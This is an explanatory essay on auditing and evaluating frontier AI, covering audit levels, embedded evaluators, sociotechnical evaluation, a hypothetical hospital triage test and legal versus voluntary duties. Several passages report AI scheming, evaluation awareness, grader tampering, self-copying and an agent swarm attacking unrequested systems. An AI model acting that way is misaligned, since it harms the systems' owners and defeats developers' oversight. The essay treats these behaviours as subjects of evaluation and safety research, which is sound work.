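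AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on tools that are not ready. To rule out a secret training run, auditors must account for what the company's chips were doing, which is technically hard. They also need ways to test a model without exposing the company's secrets or their own questions. Anthropic and AISI have tried one such system with the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small models that are not used commercially. AAL-3 also requires someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

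### Why the company is the thing to audit

Auditors can be right about everything they tested and still be wrong about the company if they treat one part of the business as representative of the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error.

In the water company example, the auditors might test the public chatbot and find it safe, while a business partner uses a version with weaker safeguards. Or they might test the right version just before the company relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool. Safe parts can also combine into an unsafe system. A model that refuses to plan an attack in one conversation may help with harmless-looking pieces of it in several others, or inside software that chains many steps together. Conversely, strong controls can keep a model with worrying abilities fairly safe.

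Security can fail in a similar way if a company protects its public service well but leaves the files that contain the model poorly protected. A thief who copies those files can run the model without the service's filters, however thoroughly the company tested them. At least two frontier developers have already had AI research stolen.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at computing hardware and governance as well as models. If a company can't account for some of its computing, it may be hiding a training run or may not know what its own teams are doing. Interviews can reveal that staff take shortcuts the written policy forbids.

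It is hard to turn all this into one verdict on a whole company. Brundage and colleagues say the field still needs a standard way to combine evidence about models, hardware and governance. Until it has one, the verdict will depend heavily on the auditors' judgement, and two good teams could reach different conclusions from the same facts.

### When an audit finding expires

Parts of a company-wide audit also go out of date at different rates, since engineers can change a filter in an afternoon while safety culture may change little in a year. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year. They also suggest a separate review for each new training run, release or serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring of the model's behaviour.

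Each finding would specify the model version, safety settings and kind of use it covers. If the company connected the model to a new tool, the finding would lapse or drop to a lower level until somebody had reviewed the change. Under a comparable rule in aviation, an organisation must have its approval amended if it changes in ways that mean it no longer meets the requirements.

Auditors need to agree on how large a change to an AI system must be before it cancels an earlier finding, but they have not. If every small update cancels a finding, findings will lapse so often that nobody pays attention. If only a new model counts, a hospital could rely for months on an audit of settings that the developer has since dropped. Financial auditors have established thresholds for which errors matter, but thresholds are harder to set for AI models because a small change can have effects that are subtle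 or slow to appear.

### What tests of the finished model miss

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final checkpoint, the saved version of a model that the developer is about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes three weaknesses of this arrangement.

A developer's staff may use a model long before the public does. During that time, a model with the wrong goals might set up an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company or interfere with the training of its successor. An outsider who tests only the final version may be too late to prevent the harm.

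Much of the risk depends on the controls around the model. An outsider who can only chat with the model can't tell whether the company monitors every internal use, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. Another weakness is evaluation awareness, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

Apollo Research cites as an example an incident earlier in 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the program that was grading them. Apollo Research argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development.

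Apollo Research proposes that outsiders assess whole training runs. They would examine earlier versions of the model, the tasks it was trained on, the rewards it received and how staff responded to warning signs. For example, a model might learn halfway through training that tampering with its grader earns high scores. The finished model might hide this habit in a test, but the training records would show when it started and which rewards reinforced it.

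### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed giving outside evaluators access and set out a three-step plan to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Amodei considered this urgent because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because a more capable swarm like the one in the Hugging Face incident could do catastrophic damage.

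Amodei proposes that every frontier developer first give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. The next two steps would be coordination among companies in democratic countries and then among governments worldwide. Amodei puts evaluators first because, without them, nobody could verify that a company was keeping to an agreed pace.

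Amodei committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for its competitors, and by mid-October the company had begun to give a METR team such access. His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

Amodei cites a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The comparison makes the proposal look somewhat stronger than it is, because a bank supervisor has a regulator's powers, whereas an embedded evaluator, for now, works under an agreement with the company. Still, Amodei is a chief executive, and he accepts the main argument for auditors, which is that outsiders should not have to rely on his company's own account.

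*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that evaluators begin with three areas: how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents are permitted to do, and whether the models' goals and behaviour match what the developer intended. Evaluators would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every three months and have a clear route for raising urgent concerns.

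Embedding also helps with the worry that auditors will leak secrets. Sensitive files can stay on the company's premises, where evaluators can read them on monitored devices. Merging companies already do something similar when they let a small, separate team see confidential information that the people making commercial decisions are not allowed to see.

### Claims that evaluators can refute

Evaluators who have access to everything may not know where to look. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that the developer state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to confirm or refute before publishing what they find. The design addresses only scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers to pursue goals they did not intend.

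Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence. For each claim, the table gives an invented example of evidence against it and a reason it might remain uncertain.

| The developer's claim | Evidence that would refute it | Why it might remain uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training did not encourage the model to subvert its developers | A training task that gave higher scores for disabling a monitor | Evaluators can read only some of the training records |
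| Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion | A new test in which the model disables a monitor | The model may recognise the tests |
| The model never attempted subversion in internal use | One attempt in the logs | The logs may not cover every use |
| Monitors would detect subversive reasoning | Monitors miss an example that the evaluators planted | The model may reason in ways that it does not write down |

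As with tests for dangerous abilities, a bad result is more conclusive than a clean one. No sample of clean logs can prove the third claim, although a single attempt in the logs would disprove it. Still, the design publicly commits the developer to something that could turn out to be false.

A developer that writes the claims can also leave out an awkward one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own criteria and to widen an inquiry when they find something unexpected, which would partly close this gap. The four claims are narrow, so evaluators could confirm all of them without learning whether the model makes its users emotionally dependent or whether criminals can use it for fraud. Apollo Research presents its principles as a minimal starting point.

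Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot along these lines, which OpenAI agreed to in November 2026. Six evaluators will work inside OpenAI for four months with limited access. The pilot's length and access look closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-3, so the hope of reaching AAL-3 by early 2027 now seems optimistic.

### The terms of access

Good access is of little use if the company can stop evaluators from publishing their findings. Evaluators have mostly worked under confidential contracts, each negotiated separately, so readers often can't tell what the evaluator agreed to. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets baseline terms for these contracts. Brundage and colleagues call it the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation and report that it bars payment that depends on the results. Evaluators must also disclose possible conflicts of interest,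 including financial dependence on the developer. They choose their own methods, including what to measure and what counts as success.

A week after Amodei's proposal, more than 100 people signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), that applies similar ideas to evaluators inside companies. It sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. No frontier developer owns or governs them, and they do no other significant business with one.
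2. Each developer admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the board. The company may redact only critical matters such as trade secrets, private data and security details, and only within a time limit.
4. The company may not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and their funding continues even if they produce some.
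5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk work, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

The signatories include people who disagree sharply about how dangerous AI is, such as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Many others run or work for evaluation organisations, which stand to gain work and influence from the proposal. Apollo Research and several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* also stand to gain. Agreement among these interested parties is weaker evidence than agreement among people with nothing to gain, though they may still be right.

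The letter cites the evaluation organisations Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters of AEF-1. Its signatories want embedded evaluation to supplement, rather than replace, public disclosure and wider access for independent researchers.

A developer can still refuse to show evaluators something. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors treat an unjustified refusal as a reason for an unfavourable finding, as financial auditors do. This would give the developer a reason to disclose information even if nobody could force it to.

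### The objection that access is not evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums up the main objection. Now that leading companies have promised evaluators access, Brookings asks how to ensure that the results are useful.

If evaluators spend three months inside a company and report that they saw nothing alarming, readers need to know how many logs they read, how they chose them and what they would have found alarming. Without those details, the report mainly shows that the evaluators had access. It could even do harm, because people may trust it more than an ordinary outside test just because of that access. Advocates of better measurement also worry that people will trust weak tests too much.

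Advocates of access can accept all this and still want access first. Apollo Research itself warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record their methods and reasoning in enough detail for another team to repeat the work. They also suggest that auditors register their questions and criteria before they know the results, as scientists do, so they can't change the criteria afterwards.

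Better measurement also depends partly on access. Evaluators who can remove a model's safeguards are more likely to discover its full capabilities. No public benchmark, however valid, can show whether a company monitors all the AI agents its staff use.

The objection is strongest where nobody knows what good evidence would look like. Even without an agreed audit standard, auditors can check a company's records to see whether it ran the tests it described, followed its release procedure or left some internal uses unmonitored. It is much harder to tell whether a model has a hidden tendency to work against its developers. Access gives evaluators more places to look for signs of one, but they still have no test that could rule it out.

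## The view that evaluation must cover real use and harm to society

People who put coverage first argue that most of the harm from AI arises in the places where it is used, so better laboratory tests and more independent testers would still miss it. If a hospital buys a model, even evaluators with full access to the developer wouldn't see how tired nurses use it, which patients it serves badly or whether waiting times change.

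### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, gave this view its usual form. It sorts evaluations into three layers, each covering more context than the last. The capability layer covers the AI system and its parts, such as its outputs, training data and filters. The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use the system, including whether it works for them and how it affects them over time. The systemic impact layer covers wider effects, such as those on the care a clinic provides, the economy and the natural environment. Evaluators can work on all three layers at once.

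The idea comes from safety engineering. In older hazardous industries, engineers checked how each part could fail and added up the results. This method suits a contained process with fixed steps, but it works badly when software and people interact freely, because an accident can happen even when every part works as intended.

Evaluators test for false medical advice differently at each layer. At the capability layer, they ask medical questions and have doctors mark the answers. *Safety, accuracy, empathic communication, information quality, and readability* describes one such test, in which three senior urologists marked five chatbots' answers to 58 questions about a painful bladder condition. Every chatbot gave some unsafe answers, from three for ChatGPT to five each for DeepSeek and Doubao. These differences are too small to show which chatbot is safest.

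Testing the human interaction layer requires human participants as well as test questions. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports a randomised study of people assessing a medical problem with or without a chatbot. The models did well on their own, but people who used them judged urgency no better than the control group and were worse at identifying the condition. Users left out details the models needed, and chose badly between the possible answers the models offered, of which there were about two on average. Two common kinds of capability test did not reflect these difficulties.

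This result is a strong objection to relying on laboratory tests, because a developer could have approved the models based on their scores without human users. Newer models may ask patients better questions, but only another test with people would show whether that helps.

At the systemic layer, evaluators would ask whether more patients reach hospital too late, or whether emergency departments fill up with people frightened by a chatbot. There is little evidence on either. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes a study in which researchers gave ChatGPT-4.0 incomplete descriptions of symptoms, as a worried patient might. Expert and lay markers agreed that 31% of its 94 answers were correct. The researchers didn't count actual misdiagnoses or delayed treatment, so they showed only that harm was possible.

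A trial can miss harm of this kind, just as laboratory tests miss rare failures, yet the harm can still reach thousands of people once millions use a chatbot. To find those people, researchers would need health records and some way of knowing who had used a chatbot. They would also need to count the people who saw a doctor in time because of a chatbot.

### What developers and outsiders leave untested

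Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues also collected every safety evaluation of generative AI that they knew of up to October 2023. Three-quarters of the evaluations tested text. Four tested audio and none tested video. Existing evaluations of a harm also covered it unevenly. For example, several tests of discrimination covered only skin colour or binary gender, and left out age, religion and disability.

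Video generators have since become popular, but their public documentation is still limited. *Position: Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) reviewed the public documents for 14 widely used image and video generators. Only those for OpenAI's Sora models had sections on child safety and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Midjourney and several others had published no model card. Buyers can't tell whether these companies have safeguards they don't describe.

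In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) carried out the first large study of who reports on which social harms. They read 186 reports developers published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They also interviewed 10 people who worked for developers. For each of seven kinds of harm, a report scored 0 if it gave no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result.

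Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. The gap probably overstates how much better the outsiders are. Reuel and colleagues searched for outside work one harm at a time, so they mostly found papers that had something to report, whereas a developer's report scored zero for every harm it skipped. The scores for individual harms are more informative.

| Harm | Average score of companies' release reports (0 to 3) | What outsiders can add |
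| --- | --- | --- |
| Hateful, violent or otherwise sensitive content | 0.97 | Detailed tests of their own |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.76 | Detailed tests of their own |
| Worse performance for some groups | 0.70 | Detailed tests of their own |
| Environmental costs | 0.59 | Little, without the developer's data |
| Financial costs | 0.51 | Little, without the developer's data |
| Loss of privacy | 0.30 | Some tests, but reliable methods are scarce |
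| Poor conditions for data workers and content moderators | 0.13 | Almost nothing, without the developer's data |

Even for the best-covered harm, companies' average score is lower than the score for a vague mention. Only 15 of the 186 reports mentioned the workers who label data and moderate content.

Some reporting has also declined. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later, although the earlier figure comes from only four models. Scores for bias fell too, but they recovered in the last quarter of the study, so that decline is less certain.

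The interviews help explain the pattern. One company employee said that firms often run these evaluations only if they help the business "or if regulation forces us". Another said companies leave out environmental figures because they don't want to look bad. Developers used to publish these figures, so they evidently know how to produce them. But there are no reliable methods for evaluating privacy and working conditions, so a disclosure rule alone would produce little of value there.

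These scores measure what developers publish, and developers may test more than they report. *ES-Trace* (2026) warns that researchers who read only model cards miss what developers disclose elsewhere. Reuel and colleagues reduced this problem by also reading technical reports and blog posts. But they deliberately left out effects on people and society that depend on how a model is used, so their study provides little evidence about the human interaction and systemic layers.

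In *Evaluation Cards*, an overlapping team (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with a much larger database of about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Several organisations had reported the same measurement in 181 cases, and in about half of these their scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold. The database tracks the quality of reporting and doesn't show which harms lack tests, but it suggests that much of the existing coverage consists of single results that no one else has checked.

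Harm that builds up slowly gets little attention in AI evaluations. Most safety evaluations judge single replies to prompts that researchers wrote, according to *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024). Tests with longer conversations are often designed around a malicious user, so they don't help researchers study how a chatbot affects a lonely teenager who talks to it every night. Newer tests let models use tools and work with other agents. Yet *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026), which maps these tests, found the least coverage of complex systems that change as people use them, where small errors can accumulate from one session to the next.

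### Why deployers must evaluate too

Supporters of wider coverage conclude that safety depends on more than the model itself. The US National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) records a workshop at which Arvind Narayanan gave the example of phishing emails, which trick people into giving up money or passwords. An email asking a colleague to pay an invoice may be ordinary office work or fraud, depending on who sends it. A model that refused to write any such email would be useless in an office, but one that writes them will help some fraudsters. The amount of harm depends on email filters and on whether staff check before they pay.

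The harm from a model's mistakes also depends on where it is used. A model that gets 2% of its answers wrong may be fine for an office helpdesk but dangerous for calculating drug doses. The developer sells one model to thousands of customers and knows little about their records, staff or procedures, while the customers can't see how the developer trained the model.

Deployers can't take over all of the evaluation. A hospital that finds a fault in a model can't repair it and can only restrict the tool, work around the problem or stop using it. Deployers' tests therefore supplement the developer's tests, and the importance of context doesn't justify less testing by developers.

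### Singapore's pilot

Singapore has tried this kind of testing on real applications. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how the foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of a government agency, paired 17 organisations that used or sold generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications included a bank's internal chatbot, an airport's virtual assistant and a tool for screening job candidates. Twelve of the applications served staff and five served the public.

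Most deployers worried mainly about accuracy, compliance with their industry's rules, and offensive or unsafe content. Testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks except to check for offensive or unsafe content, because no public benchmark covers a company's own documents. In 13 of the 17 cases, finding or creating suitable test data was a major difficulty. Many tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, though a few took hundreds of hours. Most testers used a few hundred test cases.

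At Changi General Hospital, the application summarised medical reports and recommended follow-up checks for each patient. The tester, Softserve, compared its final text with an expert's and also checked the facts it had extracted from the reports. Softserve then ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guideline to see what the recommendation should have been. These extra checks help to locate errors. If a tool miscounts the polyps in a colonoscopy report, a general score for summary quality may barely change, even though the advice could be wrong.

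Specialists can get the statistics wrong too. In a guest article in the report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI wrote that catching a 1-in-10,000 failure with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts, when it takes about 92,000.

The pilot showed that outsiders can test ordinary applications at moderate cost. It didn't show whether the tests made anyone safer, because the AI Verify Foundation chose not to see the results. The deployers volunteered and decided which risks mattered, so the pilot may have missed careless firms and risks that deployers found awkward to examine.

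In AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?*, participants asked for cheaper tools, accredited testers and standards that would lead two testers to the same result for the same system. Singapore made the scheme permanent in July 2025. According to *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), each test now lasts up to three months and ends with a published case study, but doesn't bring regulatory approval. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the scheme had covered 30 applications in 14 sectors by May 2026. That is still very few, but Changi General Hospital returned with a second tool, a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about clinical guidelines. Its return is a small sign that the hospital found the first test worthwhile.

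### How a hospital could make evaluation routine

A hypothetical hospital's emergency department sees 200 patients a day. A company offers the hospital a triage assistant, which asks patients about their symptoms and suggests how soon a doctor should see them. The numbers that follow are invented.

The hospital begins with an inventory of the AI its staff already use, including tools that nobody bought for clinical work. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA OIG), found that 79 of the 135 prompts staff had shared on an internal site were clinical. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) reports that Ontario's auditor general found public servants could access unapproved and insecure AI tools. If nurses already paste symptoms into a general chatbot, testing only the newly purchased tool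 would miss part of the risk.

Each tool then gets a named owner and a risk tier. For the triage assistant, the owner is a senior emergency doctor with time set aside for the job. The tier is high, because a mistake could kill someone and busy nurses may not catch it. A tool that drafts staff newsletters would need only a short checklist. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025) describes a similar UK government framework, in which teams choose tests to suit the system, its use and its risk, and keep testing after launch.

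The next step is a local test, in which the assistant runs for six weeks while nurses triage 8,400 patients without seeing its suggestions. Later records show that 420 of the patients, or 5%, needed urgent care. The owner counts how many of these urgent patients the assistant missed and how many the nurses missed. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure, because a tool that labelled every patient non-urgent would be right 95% of the time.

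| Urgent patients | Missed by the assistant | Missed by nurses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 378 who did not need an interpreter | 19 (5%) | 27 (7%) |
| 42 who needed an interpreter | 9 (21%) | 3 (7%) |
| All 420 | 28 (7%) | 30 (7%) |

On average the assistant looks as good as the nurses, but much worse for patients who need an interpreter. The numbers are small, but the possible harm is serious enough for the owner to exclude those patients until the company has improved the tool and the hospital has tested it again.

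The silent test covers only the assistant, so nurses also work through past cases with and without its advice. The owner includes some wrong suggestions in the advice, because a nurse who would have spotted the danger alone may defer to the assistant. The hospital also checks how the assistant affects the whole department. If it labels 15% of patients urgent instead of 5%, 30 people a day will join the urgent queue instead of 10, and the sickest may wait longer.

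Once the assistant is in use, the owner checks missed cases in each patient group every month and tracks how often nurses overrule the assistant. If nurses overrule it less often, the assistant may have improved or the nurses may have stopped checking, so the owner has to read some of the cases to find out which. The contract requires the company to announce every change to the model, and the stored test cases are run again after each change.

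The nurse in charge of a shift can switch the assistant off without asking anyone, and staff practise triage without it so that they are ready when this happens. The owner also sets in advance a limit at which the hospital suspends the assistant, such as missing 10% of urgent patients in any month.

These checks need a budget. If two clinicians each review the 600 hardest cases from the silent test at five minutes a case, that step alone takes 100 hours of their combined time. The hospital should include this work and the monitoring in the price of the assistant, or the checks will probably stop in the first busy winter. A small clinic would struggle to pay for them on its own.

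These steps require no scientific advance, but several take power or time away from somebody. The purchasing department can no longer sign a contract before the test, and managers have to accept that a nurse may switch off a tool they have paid for. A hospital that hasn't settled these matters before the first bad result will probably find reasons to ignore that result.

### How affected people could take part

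The hospital's test found a problem with interpreters because someone thought to look for one. Patients might have suggested other groups to check. At the National Academies workshop, Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology suggested advisory councils drawn from affected communities. She said that when advocates asked why New York City's law on auditing hiring tools left out disability, they were told that such discrimination would be too hard to measure. A council with a say in the design might have rejected that reason.

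Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University told the same workshop that frontline workers and community members who take part in evaluations rarely get real power over what evaluators measure. He wants experts in the work, such as nurses, to help define success before anybody builds a tool.

The hospital could pay a panel of patients and carers, including people who use interpreters and people with disabilities, to help design the local test. The panel might consider being sent home with no way to return worse than a long wait, which would change how the owner scores mistakes. It could have the right to add test cases and see the results before the hospital signs the contract. If managers overruled the panel, they would have to explain why in public.

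A dozen people can't represent a whole city, so Holstein suggests using interviews and observation to work out what to measure, then larger samples to check whether a problem is widespread. AI also affects people other than patients, such as the workers who label training data. They may live in another country and never meet the hospital's staff, so the developer or an outside evaluator would have to consult them.

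### Whether breadth distracts from catastrophe

A critic might object that breadth takes attention away from the worst risks. Few people can judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and they would have less time for this if they also had to evaluate energy use or stereotypes. Unlike a biased chatbot, an engineered pandemic could kill millions. A long list of harms also lets a developer score well on the easy ones. Singapore's pilot gives this worry some support, since participants found the published lists of AI risks daunting and had trouble deciding which risks applied to them.

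The objection is weak for deployers, because a nurse who tests a triage assistant takes no time from a virologist. Specialists in catastrophic risk also need to look beyond the laboratory. For example, uplift studies belong to the human interaction layer because they test people as well as the model. How quickly a water company can restore supply after an attack also partly determines whether the attack becomes a disaster.

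The objection is stronger inside a frontier developer, where one safety team may have to cover everything before a launch. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research described to the workshop a way of ranking risks by multiplying an event's severity by its probability. A 1-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths then counts the same as 100 certain deaths, so unlikely catastrophes still rank near the top. But nobody knows such probabilities well, and a team under pressure could lower its estimate until the risk no longer ranked as a priority.

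A safer arrangement would reserve staff and testing time for catastrophic risks. Developers would still test for bias and publish the data only they have. Deployers would test their own uses, and public bodies would pay for studies of effects no single company can see.

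## The case for legal duties and the case for voluntary evaluation

A developer that evaluates the risk of rare catastrophes pays for staff and testing time every year, while a rival that skips this work can spend the same money on releasing earlier. Supporters of legal duties would remove the rival's advantage by making evaluation compulsory, or at least expensive to skip. Supporters of voluntary evaluation think customers and insurers can remove that advantage with less damage.

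### The case for legal duties

Suppose two developers claim that their models are safe, but only one has paid to have its model tested. Buyers who can't tell the models apart won't pay more for the tested one. Economists call the result adverse selection. The better product costs more to make but earns no more, so it gradually leaves the market. Brundage and colleagues think frontier AI is prone to this. They add that if only some companies accept audits, the responsible ones bear the cost while the public stays exposed to risks from the others.

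Some leading developers have asked for legislation. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. Anthropic has also asked for mandatory checks, according to Sellers's *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (2026). There is a precedent in aviation, where industry leaders championed the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed aircraft would not reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards. A cynic would say that large companies favor rules their small competitors can't afford to follow. Both motives may be at work, and the requests alone are not enough to tell them apart.

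Supporters of legal duties also point out that much of the harm falls on people who never chose the product. A town that loses its water after an AI-assisted attack cannot respond by changing supplier, as a hospital with a poor triage tool can. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, similarly distinguishes accidents involving a company's product from other accidents. Market pressure adds to the threat of lawsuits when the product is involved, but provides too little discipline for other accidents, especially catastrophes.

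This argument applies to only part of a broad evaluation, because customers do have reason to care about errors that hurt them. But they can act on that concern only if they notice the harm. A lonely user who becomes dependent on a chatbot may be its most loyal customer, so the developer could make more money by deepening the dependence.

Companies can also withdraw voluntary evaluations. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI told Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that companies' efforts were good but "only based on their goodwill", which he didn't think was enough. The fall in environmental reporting since 2022 shows that a voluntary practice can decline without any announcement. Governments change their minds too, as the Trump administration did when it narrowed the definition of high-impact AI. A legal duty therefore isn't permanent, but a company can't cancel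 it on its own in the month before a launch.

### The case for voluntary evaluation

The White House prefers that the industry police itself. An official told Curi that companies have the most expertise in AI and have "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models" if they consider the situation dire. On this view, a regulator would depend on the companies to know what to ask them, and its information would be out of date by the time it recorded their answers.

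The companies' knowledge is a good reason to let them help design the tests, but a weaker reason to let them decide whether to run the tests or report the results. A bank also knows its own accounts better than anyone else, but that isn't a strong reason to let it decide whether to have them audited. The same official complained that the top companies "haven't agreed on anything". That supports the case for legal duties, because a common rule is most useful when competitors can't agree on one.

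The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed two California laws on AI auditing because they would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. Such state laws could entrench weak tests, and a developer might also have to satisfy a different set of auditors in every state. If ten states each required their own basic audit, a company would pay $3 million to $6 million for roughly the same information, based on Brundage and colleagues' estimate of $300,000 to $600,000 per audit.

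California will not bar unregistered auditors from covered work until 2029, which leaves some time for methods to improve. Fragmentation is a good argument against fifty state laws but not against one national law. OpenAI supported both California bills while asking for national rules, and Governor Newsom, who signed them, also called for federal regulation. As long as the federal government leaves the matter to companies, states will probably keep legislating, so those who most dislike differing state laws have a reason to want a federal duty.

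Fixed costs are a further objection. A $500,000 audit costs 10% of annual revenue for a company that earns $5 million a year, and 0.005% for one that earns $10 billion. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that an assurance process too expensive for small firms would leave gaps across the market. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, but the exemption would also cover a small company with a dangerous product. Voluntary schemes don't avoid the problem. If every hospital insists on a certificate that costs $500,000, a small supplier that can't afford it loses those customers, as it would if the law required the certificate.

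The objection that a duty would give false comfort is harder to answer. Scholars on both sides of the debate fear box-ticking, in which a company satisfies a list of requirements without becoming safer. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more auditing, warn that financial auditors still struggle with focusing on procedure, which can lead them to miss wider problems. They also describe an "expectations gap" between the public, who believe an audit guarantees there is no fraud, and auditors, who promise much less. A compulsory certificate could widen that gap, because people tend to assume the government has checked whatever the law requires.

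Voluntary evaluation can also create false comfort, however. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 calls for outside assessments but doesn't specify who is qualified to do them. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, argues that two developers could keep the same promise with very different degrees of rigour, and that customers could mistake a favourable report on a narrow question for a general endorsement. She would gain from stricter rules on who may do the work, but her point about narrow reports still holds.

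### Two companies and one decision

An invented example shows what each side must assume. Two companies, Alder and Birch, sell similar AI models, and each earns $100 million a year before the costs below.

- A broad evaluation costs $20 million a year.
- A company that skips evaluation while its rival evaluates can release earlier, which moves $15 million of profit from the rival to itself.
- Each company that skips makes a scandal more likely. A scandal would frighten customers away from the whole industry, so each skipper costs both companies an expected $15 million a year.

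Alder's yearly profit then depends on both decisions.

| | Birch evaluates | Birch skips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alder evaluates | $80 million | $50 million |
| Alder skips | $100 million | $70 million |

Alder earns $20 million more by skipping evaluation, whatever Birch does. Birch faces the same figures, so both skip and earn $70 million each, although each would earn $80 million if both evaluated. Voluntary evaluation can therefore break down even when neither company is reckless, and a company that cares only about profit might ask for a law requiring both to evaluate.

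The two companies might still keep an informal bargain if each can see what the other does. If Alder skips this year, it gains $20 million, but Birch will presumably skip from next year, and Alder will then earn $10 million a year less than under the bargain. Two years of lower earnings would cancel Alder's gain. Such a bargain is much harder to maintain with ten competitors, or with one newcomer desperate for customers.

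Customers can change the result. Suppose a trustworthy certificate shows which companies have evaluated, and hospitals and banks prefer certified suppliers strongly enough to move $30 million of profit from an uncertified company to a certified one. Alder now earns $80 million if it evaluates and $70 million if it skips, whatever Birch does. Both companies therefore evaluate without a legal duty to do so. Any preference worth more than $20 million is enough. Brundage and colleagues give a real example, in which manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories to certify consumer products because people avoid products without a trusted certificate.

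But customers have to be able to tell a good certificate from a bad one. If Birch can buy a shallow evaluation for $2 million and its certificate looks the same as Alder's, Birch saves $18 million and loses no customers. Alder will soon do the same. Customers would still demand certificates, but that demand would no longer give either company a reason to pay for a thorough evaluation.

The table also leaves out harm to outsiders. Suppose each company's evaluation removes a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a disaster that would cost other people $40 billion. The expected benefit is $40 million a year, twice the cost of the evaluation, but customers who would escape the disaster have little reason to pay for the evaluation. Voluntary evaluation could therefore work well for a hospital's triage tool but badly for a model that could be used to attack a town's water supply, even if the same company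 made both.

### Four ways to create demand

A direct mandate would require Alder and Birch to run evaluations and would fine them if they didn't. If inspectors catch one in four companies that skip the evaluation, the fine has to exceed $80 million for skipping to lose money on average. A mandate reaches every company it names, including those that don't care about their reputation. But it can achieve little without a sound standard, so the law also has to define an evaluation well enough to rule out the $2 million version.

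Public procurement rules would restrict governments to buying from companies that had passed an audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend this, with the strictest requirements for fields such as health and defence. Alder would evaluate if it would otherwise lose public contracts worth more than $20 million a year in profit. Governments can set these rules as customers, without regulating anyone else's purchases. The weakness is that the rules put no pressure on a company with no public contracts.

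Liability would make companies pay for the harm they cause and leave them to work out how to prevent it. If Alder expected to pay for the whole $40 billion disaster, evaluation would save it $40 million a year on average, well worth the $20 million cost. But if Alder has only $5 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its expected saving falls to $5 million and it skips the evaluation. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Dattani (2026) points out in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that courts are also slow, and that most cases end in settlements rather than expert investigations of what went wrong.

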